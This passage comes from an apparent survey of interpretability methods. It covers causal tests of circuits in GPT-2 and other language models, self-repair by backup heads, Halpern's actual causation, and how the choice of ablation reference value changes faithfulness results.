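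The table also corresponds to Pearl's probabilities if the population contains both clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and B1 = 1 counts as success. PN for A1 is defined over cases where A1 is on and B1 succeeds, which are the clean prompts, so noising measures PN. PS is defined over the corrupted prompts, so denoising measures PS. The earlier discussion of PNS used only clean prompts, so a researcher couldn't combine the two rates there. A1 has a PN of 1 and a PS of 0 for B1, and A3 has a PN of 0 and a PS of 1 for B2. PNS is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate.

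How this scheme classifies an additive gate depends on the definition of success, because Pearl's probabilities need a yes-or-no outcome. If success means C = 2, B1 is necessary but not sufficient, like an input to an AND gate. If success means C ≥ 1, B1 is sufficient but not necessary, like an input to an OR gate. A researcher who reports only PN and PS may therefore mistake an additive gate for an AND or OR gate.

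Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, argue that researchers can't use the full model to test whether a circuit is sufficient, because other parts of the model may supply steps the circuit lacks. They propose adding the circuit to a small network whose behaviour researchers already understand. For this network, they suggest one that predicts each token from the previous token alone. In the language model Pythia 1B, it needs about 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings.

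### Which inputs each criterion requires

The gates also determine the smallest circuit that passes each test. Here B1, B2 and C always keep running, and the circuit is a choice of inputs:

| Circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first circuit is faithful because either OR input is enough. The second passes the removal test because removing either AND input disables B1. Swapping A3 for A4 in the first circuit, or A1 for A2 in the second, makes no difference. No circuit with fewer than three inputs passes either test. Only the circuit with all four inputs is complete under knockouts.

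In this model, a circuit that passes both faithfulness and the removal test must contain all four inputs, because each input feeds only one gate and the gates feed a sum. In the earlier two-chain model, which is an OR of two ANDs, the circuit of a1, b1 and a2 passed both tests without b2. Chen and colleagues restrict their analysis to gates that feed the output directly, because gates in between make the effects hard to separate.

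### Looking for gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues labelled the edges of GPT-2 small by comparing the results of noising and denoising searches. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search kept it, and additive if both did. They did this with three search methods on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, the greater-than task, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun, as in "Many girls insulted themselves".

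A simple check on the indirect-object task supported the labels. Removing two AND edges into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as an S-Inhibition Head and an Induction Head that both feed a Name Mover, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head.

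Chen and colleagues also built circuits from both directions at once and compared them with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more, as expected if they contain more of the alternative routes. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, two noising-only circuits differed by about 22 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits when the search method was ACDC, and by about 90 more when it was EdgePruning. A search that needs only one input per OR gate keeps an arbitrary one, which would explain the extra variation.

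The combined circuits were no more faithful than the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits' superiority hard to demonstrate and their contribution largely theoretical. They measure completeness with the removal test, so the experiments don't show how the circuits behave when only part of a circuit is missing. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more, some additive edges will appear only there and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the same number of edges in both searches, which is a working assumption. The three gates include no equivalent of NOT, so they can't describe a head that keeps its own backup inactive.

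### Indirect effects

The toy model has two possible values for each component, but real activations vary continuously, so researchers usually report effect sizes. Let Y be the logit difference, a the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M a set of components. M(a) stands for the activations of M on prompt a. Then:

- natural indirect effect: NIE(M) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- pure indirect effect: PIE(M) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

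The first is the loss from noising M, which measures necessity, and the second is the gain from denoising it, which measures sufficiency. It helps to check each paper's definitions, because Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what interpretability papers now call the "pure indirect effect".

Since M can be any set, these definitions also cover the circuit tests. If researchers knock out components with corrupted activations, the signed faithfulness gap, F(M) − F(C) in the earlier notation, is the NIE of everything outside the circuit. The removal test measures the NIE of the circuit itself. Unlike PN and PS, both quantities are averages of effect sizes.

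In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study the difference between the two effects, NIE minus PIE, which they call the interaction. In the toy model it is +1 for A1, −1 for A3 and 0 for B1. A positive interaction means that the component matters more when the rest of the model has clean information, and a negative one means that it matters less. Components can also interact with each other, so adding up their individual NIEs can give the wrong NIE for the set. A3 and A4 each have an NIE of 0, but the pair has an NIE of 1. A1 and A2 each have an NIE of 1, and the pair also has an NIE of 1.

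The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly over the range of the patch. Otherwise it tends to grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations, so it depends partly on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the NIE and PIE rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted indirect-object prompt swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

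With the unrelated names, each ranking misses a different part of the indirect-object circuit. Name Mover 9.9 ranks first by PIE, at 2.58, but twelfth by NIE, at only 0.29, because other heads largely make up for its loss. All nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads are among the top 26 heads by NIE, but restoring any one of them alone in a corrupted run does almost nothing, and only one is in the top 26 by PIE. These heads depend on other heads and on the prompt containing a repeated name.

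In the same experiments, knocking out the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Knocking out the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone. A model without its circuit can therefore do worse than a model with no working heads, so the low score in the removal test is not entirely due to the loss of the circuit's own contribution.

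### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which a network compensates for a knockout, explains the small NIE of head 9.9. It also explains why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers. Gong and colleagues found an 11% drop on their own prompts. They traced the recovery to the eight documented backups, whose combined direct contribution to the output rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

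In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair was not peculiar to GPT-2 or to names. They studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They knocked out one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared two measures:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token.
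- The total effect is how much that score changes after the knockout, when later layers can react.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a knockout also removes information that later layers use. After a knockout of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 increased its own contribution. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed, and nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

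Wang and colleagues suggested that backup components develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails, but they didn't test this.

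Self-repair also makes it risky to build a causal account one edge at a time. Mueller points out that counterfactual dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. The output may depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A. For example, the Name Movers affect the backups and the backups affect the output, but knocking out the Name Movers barely changes the output because the backups compensate for the direct loss.

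### Finding the backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already knew what the Name Movers did and knocked them out as a group. Gong and colleagues' method also needs a known primary group, but it finds that group's backups automatically. It knocks out the group and ranks heads by how much their effect on the whole output distribution grows.

When comparing a documented backup head with another head chosen at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The result depends on removing the right group of heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them, and kept the 16 best matches. When these sets were removed instead of the Name Movers, the figure dropped to about 40%, which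 is worse than chance. A method tailored to the task, which measures the change in each head's contribution to the correct name, reached 97%, slightly better than their 94%.

To check that the heads carried out the repair, Gong and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers while holding the eight documented backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could change, so holding them fixed added 0.57 to the loss. Holding their method's top eight heads fixed instead added 0.90. The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of head. Across twelve tests, heads whose effect increased more also tended to carry out more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

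The documented backup heads do not all behave alike. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that head 10.2 fits the description well, since knocking it out lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the Name Movers are removed. Head 11.2 itself lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 after the Name Movers are removed. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which behave most like Name Movers, have about the same effect in both cases, so on this measure they look more like additional Name Movers than backups.

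### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate after a knockout. They suggest looking to actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) uses a standard example from that field that has the same structure as self-repair.

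Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Under the usual legal "but for" test, something counts as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Knocking out a single component applies the same test. Suzy's throw fails it, even though her rock broke the bottle.

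Halpern's solution is to hold some of the other facts at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. In his definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W and an alternative value x′ such that, if X had been x′ and every variable in W had kept its actual value, the outcome would not have happened.
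3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing does not count as another cause. Halpern uses "witness" for the combination of W, its values and the alternative x′. Interpretability papers usually use the word only for the components they hold fixed.

To apply the definition, we need variables for whose rock hits the bottle as well as for who throws. Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws. Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock didn't actually hit, so we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. Then neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still shatters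 the bottle whatever we hold fixed.

Pearl's probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) don't hold other actual facts fixed when they change a possible cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and the bank would have rejected a woman with good credit anyway, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the "but for" test. If we hold fixed that Alice never failed a credit check, being a man would have got her the loan, so her gender was the cause. PN and PS give her credit a comparable share of the responsibility, even though the bank never checked it.

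Pearl began from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning that some collection of actual events was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) proves that Halpern's 2015 definition is one way of making this idea precise, and argues that two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl are not. Beckers prefers a different definition because it gives more consistent answers on a set of closely related examples.

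### Preemption and overdetermination

Suzy's throw preempted Billy's because it prevented his rock from having its effect. In overdetermination, both causes operate fully and either would have been enough, as when two lit matches start one forest fire. The OR gate in the toy model is overdetermined on a clean prompt because A3 and A4 are both on.

Witnesses solve only the first problem. If we turn A3 off and hold A4 at its actual value, which is on, B2 is still 1. Under Halpern's definition, neither input is a cause of B2 = 1 by itself, but the pair is, because turning both off changes the outcome and turning off only one does not. Each input is therefore "part of a cause", and Beckers notes that Halpern later suggested treating this as what people ordinarily mean by a cause.

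Minimality, the circuit criterion, handles redundancy differently. It knocks the other components out, whereas a witness holds them at their original values. Suppose a primary component keeps its backup inactive, and compare this pair with two components that both work all the time. The entries show whether each test detects an effect:

| Test | Primary | Inactive backup | Either of two active components |
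|---|---|---|---|
| Noise it alone | No | No | No |
| Denoise it alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimality: knock the other out first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Witness: hold the other at its original value | Yes | No | No |

Minimality detects all three, so it can show that a component is able to contribute, but not whether it did on this prompt. By the same standard, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because it makes a difference once Suzy's is removed. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also allowed such changes to other variables, and needed an extra condition to exclude Billy. The witness test instead identifies the component that produced the behavior while its backup was inactive. Denoising gives the same answer for that pair without needing a witness, but as the AND gate shows, it misses components that have to work together.

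Real backups fall between the last two columns. The eight documented backups already contribute 0.57 directly in the intact model, so holding them at their original outputs leaves part of the redundancy in place. Holding them fixed also creates a state that the network never reaches by itself, in which the Name Movers have failed but the backups have not changed their outputs.

### Averaging over witnesses

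Halpern's second condition is met if any suitable witness exists, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed or left free, so n variables allow 3ⁿ combinations. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) reports finding every minimal cause of a network's predictions with up to 28 linked input variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. The search was feasible because the method rules out large groups of combinations at once. In 68.7% of the cases studied, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as the variables, there are about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

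Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling. They draw candidate causes and witnesses, measure the effect of each draw, and report the mean as a graded score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The main risk, which they acknowledge, is that averaging over many uninformative witnesses can hide the effect of a rare informative one. Suppose eight backups could each take over completely, and each draw holds each of them fixed with probability one half. Only 1 draw in 256 would hold all eight fixed and reveal the primary component's effect.

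*Slaying the Hydra*, the October 2026 paper by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, applies this idea to circuits. Each draw divides the model's components into three groups. One group, M, takes its corrupted values. A second, W, contains components downstream of M, which the researcher pins to their clean values. The rest recompute as usual. The effect of a draw is

NIE(M; W) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a)),

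and the witness-integrated effect is its average over many draws of M and W. Pinning every backup would repeat Gong and colleagues' freezing experiment, but averaging doesn't require the researcher to know in advance which heads are backups.

On the indirect-object circuit, witnesses reversed the order of the two groups:

| | Name Movers | Backup Name Movers |
|---|---|---|
| NIE without witnesses | 0.14 | 0.74 |
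| Witness-integrated NIE | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backups look about five times as important as the Name Movers they are supposed to back up, but with witnesses, the Name Movers score almost twice as high as the backups. The method was designed to produce this result, and researchers already knew the roles in this circuit, so the example illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The backups' score of 0.60 is still far from zero, which fits the other evidence that several of them are active on ordinary prompts.

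When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the score to find new circuits, pinning witnesses often made the results worse. Their method learns which sets of attention heads have the largest effect. They evaluated the resulting circuits on three measures: faithfulness, the damage caused by removing the circuit, and how specific that damage was to the task. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the damage more specific but lowered the other two. Their default settings for all three models pin no witnesses.

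These comparisons come from a statistical model fitted to the training runs, and the drops on GPT-2 small and Llama were only about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so they are weak evidence that witnesses do harm. The evaluation also puts witnesses at a disadvantage, because it lets every component outside the patched set recompute and compensate. A ranking of heads by their contribution to the original run may not be the best guide to which heads to remove when other components can compensate. Training on sets of heads instead of single heads improved all three scores on every model. This may leave less for witnesses to add, because patching a primary head together with its backup already prevents the backup from taking over.

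## What counts as switching a component off

Faithfulness, completeness, minimality and Pearl's probabilities all compare a network that has a component with one that lacks it. But a transformer needs some value for every head's output, because later layers add up the numbers they receive. A researcher who removes a head's output therefore has to replace it with other numbers, and no replacement is equivalent to the head being absent.

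An invented example shows how much the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the right answer is the first name in the sentence and 9 when it is the second. The next layer subtracts 10, then favours the first name if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The score is the margin for the right name, and a positive score counts as success. The right answer is the first name in half the prompts and the second in the other half, and the intact network scores 1 on every prompt.

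| Replacement | Score when the first name is right | Score when the second name is right | Average score | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The average, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The value from a random prompt | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The value from a prompt with the opposite answer | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The first three replacements give the same average score for different reasons. The next layer is set up for values near 10, so 0 acts as overwhelming evidence for the second name. The average value carries no information about the answer. A value from a random prompt carries information about that prompt's answer, which matches the correct one half the time. The component's probability of necessity is 0.5 or 1 depending on the replacement, although the network and the prompts are the same throughout.

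### What each value takes away

A component's activation on prompt x is the sum of a constant part μ, its average over some reference set of prompts, and a part δ(x) that varies with the prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain why knockouts disagree. Zero removes both parts, while the average removes only δ(x). A resampled value, taken from another prompt x′, keeps μ but swaps δ(x) for δ(x′). The three values therefore answer different questions:

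- Zero: what happens if the component contributes nothing at all, including its constant part?
- Average: what happens if its output no longer depends on the prompt?
- Resampled: what happens if it responds as though the prompt were a different one?

Wang and colleagues decided against using zero as the replacement value because later components may rely on μ as a built-in offset, as the next layer does in the example. They also found that using zero gave noisy results.

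If μ is close to zero, the first two questions have nearly the same answer. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy from the two kinds of knockout. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the average activation was around 0.0001 or smaller, and the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.54. The choice of knockout therefore matters more in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence about circuits, than in many newer models.

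### Averages over which sentences?

Replacing a component's output with its average removes only the information that varies across the averaged sentences. In the indirect-object task, every sentence repeats a name, so a Duplicate Token Head always signals that a name has occurred before. Its average over task sentences would contain that signal. A researcher who used this average would remove only part of the head's effect and might conclude that the head does little.

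This is why Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. No name repeats within these sentences, so the averages lack the duplication signal. They also averaged within each template separately, because the same token position might hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

Replacing a component's values with those from a paired prompt similarly misses the parts of a circuit that handle what the two prompts share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which a model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name varies across pairs, but both prompts in a pair use the same one, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing the values with averages over the whole dataset reveals that part.

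### The 87% figure under other knockouts

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices affect published faithfulness scores. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure Wang and colleagues had used to get the 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had knocked out nodes by replacing their outputs with averages over about seven three-name sentences per template, and had let each circuit head run only at the token positions where the circuit uses it.

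| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Knock out edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from individual three-name sentences instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Steadily higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Even with the procedure fixed, the middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

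A node knockout replaces a head's output for every later component, whereas an edge knockout replaces only what one later component receives from it. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the edge test matches their hypothesis best, and a median well over 100% on that test is awkward for the hypothesis. The edge test disables everything the node test disables, plus any connections between circuit heads that the circuit doesn't list. Those connections presumably lower the logit difference on balance, so an account of the circuit ought to mention them.

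Knocking out individual edges can give lower scores than knocking out whole outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that models of 410 million parameters or more kept 35% to 90% accuracy when the researchers zeroed whole outputs, but at most 0.5% when they zeroed individual edges.

The docstring circuit, from a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, was just as sensitive. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered it, tested it by replacing the values of nodes with resampled ones. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, replacing values with averages gave far better scores than resampling did. Heimersheim and Janiak could therefore have been much more or much less confident in their circuit, depending on the method they chose. Scores were low when the heads could run only at the positions named in the circuit, which suggests that the circuit also does a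 good deal of its computation at other positions.

A third case shows how the choice of replacement values can change the baseline, which is the model's accuracy when all its activations are replaced. Pythia 2.8B has to recall whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When averages replace all its activations, the model is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When the replacements come from an athlete in a different sport, it is right 0% of the time, because they supply a wrong answer. The circuit that Miller and colleagues tested also scored 0% with these replacements, although its discoverers had wanted only to locate where the recall happens, not to find a full circuit.

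### Replacing nearly everything

Faithfulness tests are especially exposed to this problem because they replace most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers removed the components they had identified as important for a prediction, and replacing them with zero, average or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When they instead kept only those components and replaced the rest, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros can make a circuit look better than it is because most of what a model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it will predict. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes those negative contributions too, so the token's score can end up higher than in the intact model.

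*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the same kind of sensitivity in new docstring circuits, which the researchers had found and tested using values from corrupted prompts. When they used averages instead, a 512-edge circuit still had an accuracy of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B, but one in Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00. Circuits that withstood a change of reference value generally included most of the network.

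In the November 2026 study *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the choice determined whether the test was useful. The researchers kept the heads they had named in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. The table gives the model's preference for the right label, in nats, first for rare-word labels such as "zorp" and then for symbol labels such as "foo". The intact model's preferences were about 1.13 and 0.55.

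| Reference value | Named heads kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over natural text | −0.79 / −0.88 | −0.83 / −0.79 | −0.82 / −0.81 |
| Values from a matched prompt | 0.67 / 0.27 | 0.16 / −0.10 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

With averages over natural text, the named heads did no better than random heads or none at all. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the study's prompts. The researchers conclude that replacing about a thousand heads with these averages gave the late layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. With matched prompts, the circuit kept about half of the preference and did clearly better than random heads. The increase from 67 named heads in the first row to 79 in the second can't explain the whole change, because the preference with no heads kept also rose by 0.7 to 1 nat. Averages over matched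 prompts gave 0.88 and 0.33 for the same 79 heads.

Even matched replacement values had to be chosen carefully. The dataset stored each prompt in several consecutive rows with different labels, and the researchers at first took replacement values from the next row. For symbol labels, that row held the same sentences with another invented pair of labels, so the replacement values carried helpful information and the circuit scored 0.49 nats above the intact model. After the researchers corrected the mistake, the circuit scored 0.28 nats below the intact model. In another dataset, the next row had the two labels swapped, so the same mistake supplied evidence for the wrong answer.

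### States the network never reaches by itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a knockout does damage. Deletion removes information that later components need, while spoofing inserts information that either makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with information from other components. When there is a conflict, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their output may be poor for that reason alone. The measured damage therefore includes both effects, although a claim that the component is necessary concerns only deletion.

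Activations can leave their normal range even when every number in the patch comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. An average can also be unnatural, as in the example at the start of this section, where the component never outputs its average value of 10.

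Unnatural states can also make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units, whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. There are two kinds of input in each class. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B input:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
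| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both kinds of B into A. But for the first kind it works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the success doesn't show how the network recognises class A. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway. They also point out that moving activations outside their normal range is often harmless, for example when the change has no effect on later layers, and that whether it does harm depends on the researcher's claim.

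Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones can fail to show whether an intervention succeeded properly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which successful interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying those interventions in every model. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded properly.

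Their alternative limits neurons further downstream to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

The problem may be uncommon in practice, at least in some models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in one test of subject–verb agreement. That test was more likely to find the problem because it used an optimised intervention from which Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Their check would also miss many pathways that consist of unusual combinations of neuron activations.

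### The least harmful replacement

Li and Janson propose to reduce spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, the "optimal ablation" value is

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M),

where L is a measure of how far the altered model's output is from the intact model's. They find a* by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because the damage from a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest term.

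On the indirect-object task, Li and Janson measured the damage from knocking out each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. The table shows how much of the damage remained with the best constant, for the median component:

| Usual reference value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the usual damage |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11% |
| Value from a random task sentence | 18% |
| Average over task sentences | 33% |
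| Average over three-name sentences | 32% |
| Value from the same sentence with three unrelated names | 89% |

If this is right, most of the damage in a typical zero knockout comes from inserting the value zero, not from losing the component's information. Using optimal constants also changes how hand-built circuits compare with automatic ones. With the other reference values, an automatic search found circuits that had fewer edges than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and did 84% to 85% less damage. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the older tests had underrated the hand-built circuit.

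But the best constant isn't neutral either, because Li and Janson fit it to the task sentences, which all repeat a name. For a Duplicate Token Head, it could therefore include the signal that a name has occurred before, which Wang and colleagues chose their three-name sentences to remove. Low damage would then mean only that the head supplies little information that differs between task sentences. A faithfulness test also fits a constant for every component with a disabled connection, and some of these constants may help the circuit. Li and Janson say that some spoofing can remain, since every possible value may carry some information.

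Grant and colleagues instead train interventions with a penalty that keeps the altered activation close to an average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a synthetic task, the penalty lowered one measure of distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller, and Liu and Chen's results support this.

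### Is the choice part of the question?

Miller and colleagues argue that the right reference value depends on what the researcher wants to explain. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." A researcher should use zero if the circuit is meant to include whatever determines that a name comes next, and averages if the question is only how the model picks the name.

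This reply does resolve some apparent contradictions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling the edge preserves this information, so the edge counts as unnecessary, whereas setting it to zero destroys the information, so the edge counts as essential. An earlier study had graded three resampling-based search methods against the zero-based circuit, and all three appeared to fail. All three could perfectly recover the resampling-based circuit.

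The reply is less convincing for choices that nobody meant as part of the question. Wang and colleagues computed their averages from seven sentences per template, and using more sentences raises the score, but the number of sentences was not part of what they were asking. For in-context learning, averaging over natural text did not change the question either, but it made the test unable to distinguish the named heads from random ones.

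Normalising the faithfulness score doesn't solve this problem. It corrects for a floor that changes with the reference value, but the normalised score for rare-word labels would still be about 0.02 with natural-text averages and 0.5 with matched prompts. Faithfulness percentages from studies with different reference values are therefore not comparable, even when the model and task are the same.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a common scale. If a neuron has the value a on a clean prompt and a′ on its opposite, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing its value with v is a dose of

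λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

The clean value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the opposite value −1. In the example at the start of this section, a value of zero has a dose of −10 when the first name is right and 10 when the second is. Ahmad and colleagues applied several doses to the neurons most responsible for true-or-false judgements in four models. For 68 of 81 later neurons and directions, the contribution to the answer changed roughly linearly between doses of −1 and 1, which would let researchers convert results from one dose to another. They also argue that some apparent self-repair comes from components that always oppose the signal, but less strongly as it shrinks. A single knockout can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on.

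The scale works for one number at a time, but a head's output is a long vector, and neither zero nor an average has to lie on the line between its clean and opposite values. The scale also needs an opposite for every prompt. The response levels off beyond −1, so a zero knockout at −10 can't be converted.

For now, the safer way to compare studies is to repeat each test with several reference values and look for conclusions that hold under all of them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) runs this check on fixed sets of heads. Some findings clearly hold. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from its prompt to give sums that are one too high. Knocking out a set of heads made the model return to ordinary addition in 100% of cases, whether the researchers used zero, averages or values specific to each prompt. Gong and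 colleagues' method for finding backup heads was also stable under four kinds of replacement. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% for a ranking based on knocking out one head at a time.

Other findings disappear when the replacement values change. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values but in none with averages, and it reversed in two models with zero. The researchers concluded that it came from the resampled activations, not from any specialisation in the circuits.

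## Testing whether a direction is necessary or sufficient

A network's design fixes its heads, neurons and edges in advance. But a head's output is a long vector, and a model may use different aspects of that vector for different concepts. Many researchers assume that a model represents a concept, such as the language of a text, as a direction in activation space. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product h·v, called the reading here, measures how much of the activation h lies along it. Researchers test whether the direction is necessary by removing the activation's component along it, and whether it is sufficient by increasing that component.

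### Ablation and steering in two dimensions

The two interventions are

directional ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

steering: h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength. Ablation sets the reading to 0 and leaves the rest of the activation alone, while steering raises the reading by α.

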